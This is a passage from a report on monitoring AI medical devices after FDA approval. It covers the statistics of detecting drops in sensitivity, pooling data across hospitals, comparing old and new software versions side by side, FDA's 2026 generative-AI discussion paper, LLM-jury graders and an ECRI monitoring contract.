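Pooling helps this much only if sensitivity falls by a similar amount at every hospital. Suppose only one of the ten hospitals has a scanner that the new version handles badly. A 10-point fall there lowers the pooled sensitivity by only 1 point, and detecting that would take about 7,250 cases, or more than 14 years. The hospitals should therefore also analyse their results by scanner and patient group. They must record the software version too, because they may install an update on different dates, and the pooled data would otherwise mix results from the old and new versions.

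A hospital that runs the old and new versions side by side doesn't need to know the old version's sensitivity in advance. The estimate of 86 cases assumes that the hospital already knows this sensitivity was exactly 90%. If the hospital had to estimate it from earlier patients, it would need about 199 cases for each version, or four years of data after the update. Running both versions on the same patients required 108 cases in the earlier example, which takes about 26 months at one hospital and less than three months at ten. The comparison also shows whether the update or a change in the patients caused a fall in sensitivity, because a change in the patients affects both versions.

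Running both versions side by side could even have helped the man with the collapsed lung. The old version would have raised an alert where the new one did not, and the hospital could have sent his X-ray for a second look the same day. Flagging such a case needs no statistical test, and disagreements about collapsed lungs after a rib-fracture update would immediately reveal a coupling between the two functions. But the old version has to stay available, and doctors have to review the disagreements, many of which will be false alarms from one version or the other.

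### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after?

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices asks whether the agency should sometimes "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring, though it proposes no change in policy. The monitoring options include periodic re-benchmarking (repeating the tests from before approval), having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift. Hall Render explains that the results from before approval could serve as a baseline, so a manufacturer would repeat the same tests after changing the model, its prompts or its document search.

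FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, while recognising that someone would have to evaluate these agents too. It already funds related research through a $1.29 million contract with Cognita Imaging to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, with tests on one million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

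Automated review would make it affordable to check every report instead of a sample, which could help most with rare conditions. But high overall agreement with doctors wouldn't prove that it works for those conditions. Innolitics has suggested auditing an AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%. If a condition appears in one report in 1,000, a grader that misjudged every such report and got the rest right would still score 99.9%.

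Innolitics makes the most direct case for accepting more uncertainty before approval. It argues that a pre-release study measures one version of a model in one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that early studies can bankrupt a company. Innolitics sells services to these companies, but its first argument is persuasive for shared models, because testing 20 tasks in 10 patient groups could take tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) is more cautious, calling testing before release necessary but not sufficient for AI whose faults may take time to appear.

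The detection times are a strong argument against the exchange for rare conditions. Testing on 86 archived cases before release would give the same chance of finding a fall from 90% to 80%, without leaving any patient undiagnosed. Finding it after release would leave about nine more patients undiagnosed, even if hospitals pooled their data perfectly. The exchange is easier to defend for a common condition that doctors confirm within days, provided many hospitals share results and can quickly restore the old version.

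FDA may also be unable to make manufacturers keep their side of the exchange, since the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, as Lenz noted. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". The main evidence that a product had got worse would then come from the company that had promised to monitor it.

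It is also not settled who would do the monitoring. FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter. Hospitals and medical groups had already told FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring and that many hospitals lack the resources for it, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association wants monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices without becoming too burdensome (24x7). But manufacturers often can't see a patient's later diagnosis, so they can't count missed cases unless hospitals supply the data.

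FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Opinions were already divided after FDA's 2024 advisory meeting on the subject. The industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, both before and after approval, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

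### The ECRI contract

FDA has begun to pay for monitoring that doesn't depend on manufacturers. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's Schabacker had said that the organization was helping to develop a framework for measuring devices over time and was looking for US hospitals to take part. Health Data Management reported that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

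*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), written by a doctor who runs a health AI company, describes a nationwide surveillance system with an advisory group of hospitals, more than 12 months of data, public dashboards and independent reports. Hospital recruitment is due to run until March 2027. This system is more ambitious than the one Schabacker describes, and ECRI has yet to show which one the contract will deliver.

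Pooling data from many hospitals could shorten the delay from years to months, but only if the hospitals record the right details. Finding the fault in the rib-fracture update would require the software version, the device's output for each function, the patient's age and the confirmed diagnosis, including for patients who received no alert. A dashboard showing only how often each product raised an alert would not have revealed the loss among patients over 80.
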